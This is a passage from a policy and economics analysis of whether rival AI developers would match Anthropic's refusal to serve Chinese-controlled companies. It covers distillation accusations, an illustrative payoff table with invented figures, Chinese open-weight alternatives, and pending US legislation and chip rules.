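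The Alibaba case comes closest to one developer following another. In a letter to senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation. OpenAI cut off Alibaba-linked users the same month, according to Free Press Journal and InternetUA, although the Indonesian account puts this in July. OpenAI may have looked more closely at Alibaba because of Anthropic's accusation, or it may have found the same behaviour independently. It acted against users it suspected of distillation and did not adopt a rule against Chinese ownership.

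Both companies raised the matter with the US government, but there is no sign that they agreed on which customers to refuse. Competitors that made such an agreement could be sued under US antitrust law, which can treat a joint refusal to deal as illegal. Exchanging warnings about suspicious accounts carries less legal risk, and the House report recommends more sharing of threat information.

Developers can also make distillation harder through safeguards that apply to every user, without refusing any class of customers. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

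On this evidence, vetted access spread, identity checks spread to two developers, regional blocks are common but uneven, and the ownership rule did not spread. OpenAI and Google have told a newspaper that they sell to Chinese groups' subsidiaries, so we can be fairly sure they have not adopted the ownership rule. We have no statement from Meta or xAI, so we are less sure about them.

The fact that no rival has copied Anthropic's ownership rule is also only weak evidence that none will. Between September 2025 and November 2026, five rivals had about 1.2 years each to do so, or six years in total. Suppose each had a 20% chance per year of copying the rule, independently of the others. The chance that none would have done so by now is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the lack of imitators is plausible even if rivals are fairly willing to follow. In reality, the five also respond to the same government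 and watch one another, so one new law or one defection could change several policies at once.

### What would a rival gain by matching?

An Anthropic executive expected the ownership rule to send some business to competitors, according to The Decoder. A competitor that copied the rule would lose that business and its own Chinese-controlled customers. It might gain goodwill in Washington, lower legal risk and some protection against distillation. That protection is limited because a company that wants to train on a strong American model's outputs needs only one developer willing to sell to it.

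Suppose two equally large developers, A and B, each earn $100 million of profit a year from Chinese-controlled customers. Of the combined $200 million, $40 million comes from companies suspected of distillation. If either developer serves the suspects, they copy its model, and each developer loses $50 million a year in sales as a result. If A alone refuses a group of customers, half of A's business with them moves to B and half to Chinese models. If both refuse, all of those customers move to Chinese models.

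| Yearly result (invented figures) | Decision covers only the suspects | Decision covers all Chinese-controlled customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both serve | A −$30m, B −$30m | A +$50m, B +$50m |
| A refuses, B serves | A −$50m, B −$20m | A −$50m, B +$100m |
| Both refuse | $0 each | $0 each |

A rival gains by matching a restriction that covers only customers suspected of copying. If A refuses them and B keeps serving them, B earns $20 million from its own suspected customers and $10 million from A's former ones, but then loses $50 million to the copy. B would be $20 million better off refusing them too.

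Matching does not pay when the decision covers every Chinese-controlled company. B earns $150 million by serving them all and loses $50 million to the copy, which leaves it $100 million better off than if it had matched A. B would still be $50 million better off if none of A's former customers came to it, so its main reason not to match is the business it already has.

B can do better still by refusing the suspects and serving everyone else. It then keeps $80 million of its own business, gains $40 million of A's, and avoids being copied, for a total of $120 million. OpenAI described a similar policy to the Financial Times.

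All these results depend on whether refusal prevents copying. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba were active while Anthropic's ownership rule was in force. If a joint refusal prevented only a fifth of the damage from copying, B would lose $40 million by joining A in refusing the suspects and $20 million by serving them. In this example, B should match A only if refusal prevents more than 60% of the damage. B would also have to pay for enforcement. Anthropic's detection methods include checking the time zone set on a user's computer, according to Free Press Journal.

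A cloud company that sells another developer's models earns revenue from sales that could mainly harm the developer. Under the 2024 terms, Microsoft kept 80 cents of each dollar customers spent on OpenAI's models through Azure, while OpenAI would suffer most of the harm if a customer used those models for distillation. Microsoft therefore has less reason than OpenAI to refuse such customers, which fits the report that the proposed ByteDance deal irritated OpenAI. If lawmakers make such deals politically risky, Microsoft will have its own reason to refuse them.

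### Can refused customers buy Chinese models instead?

The example assumes that half of the refused customers choose a Chinese model, and the real share may be rising. The House report found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. A Chinese-owned company that can't buy Claude has even more reason to choose a Chinese model than American companies that can.

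More than half of the customers of the Russian company MWS AI said they planned to use open Chinese models more over the next three months, Sostav reported in November 2026. Alexander Danilov, who founded the Russian platform Nodul, said companies were avoiding technology they might lose access to for geopolitical reasons. These customers are under sanctions and have few other choices, and they may not end up paying for the models they plan to use.

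In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls that might keep the country's most advanced models from foreigners. But the proposal exempts API access, web applications and software services, even when they run on a restricted model, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Under that draft, a customer refused by Anthropic could still buy API access from a Chinese developer.

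Good Chinese alternatives reduce what a rival can earn from customers Anthropic has turned away, so the rival gives up less revenue by matching the restrictions. They also mean that a refused customer's money goes to Chinese developers, which OpenAI says it wants to avoid by continuing to sell. The senators made a similar argument about sudden government restrictions, warning that companies and governments might adopt Chinese models as a hedge.

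### Proposals to make restrictions compulsory

A law that fined developers for serving suspected copiers could remove a rival's reason to keep serving them. Suppose the suspected copiers in the example brought in $80 million instead of $40 million. If both developers served them, each would lose $10 million. If A refused alone, B would make $10 million by continuing to serve them. Both would be better off if both refused, but neither could trust the other to do so without such a law.

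A law requiring developers to refuse all Chinese-controlled companies would help some developers and hurt others. In the example, A loses $50 million a year while it is the only one refusing them and nothing once B has to refuse them too, whereas B gives up $100 million. A developer that already has an ownership rule therefore has a commercial reason to want a compulsory one, whatever its other motives. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged tighter US export controls in July 2026, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

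Chris McGuire, a technology and security expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, has come closest to proposing a compulsory rule that restricts access to models based on ownership. He told the Financial Times that companies headquartered in China should be denied frontier models wherever they operate. His test is narrower than Anthropic's. It would cover Alibaba's Singapore office, but perhaps not a Chinese-owned manufacturer headquartered in Germany.

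The official measures are more limited:

| Measure | Date | What it would do | Does it bar model sales based on ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced June 2026 | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of advanced chips | No |
| ADVERSARIES Act | Introduced August 2026 | Order a review of whether US affiliates of blacklisted companies can buy controlled products that their parents can't | No, but the review could recommend changes to the law |
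| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Before Congress in November 2026 | Target distillation of American models | No, it targets conduct |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Announced November 2026 | Cut off Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres | No, it covers chips |

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, sponsored the Cloud Security Act, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). They want to stop China from renting chips it can't buy, but the bill lets cloud companies decide whether to report suspected customers, from whom they earn money. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* describes the ADVERSARIES Act, which would start a review within 90 days of becoming law. The review would cover affiliates in the United States, so it would miss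 Singapore, where OpenAI and Google made the sales that caused the argument.

*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an opinion article in a student magazine, supports the model theft bill and calls for the government to put Chinese developers implicated in distillation on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled products to foreign firms on that list. According to Zhou, the government had listed none of these developers over distillation by mid-October 2026. Listing might not end model sales, because US export controls do not comprehensively cover API access to AI models.

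The November chip rule restricts access to computing power in roughly the way Anthropic's ownership rule restricts access to Claude, since both cover Chinese companies that operate outside China. It leaves a gap, because a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could lose the right to rent advanced American chips in a nearby data centre but still buy access to an OpenAI model running on the same kind of chip.

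Closing that gap would require agreement within the US government, which was hard to get even for chips. The Commerce Department's export bureau issued the chip rule but said the Treasury had written it, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export policy at the department, called this unprecedented and thought it might indicate a breakdown in coordination between agencies.
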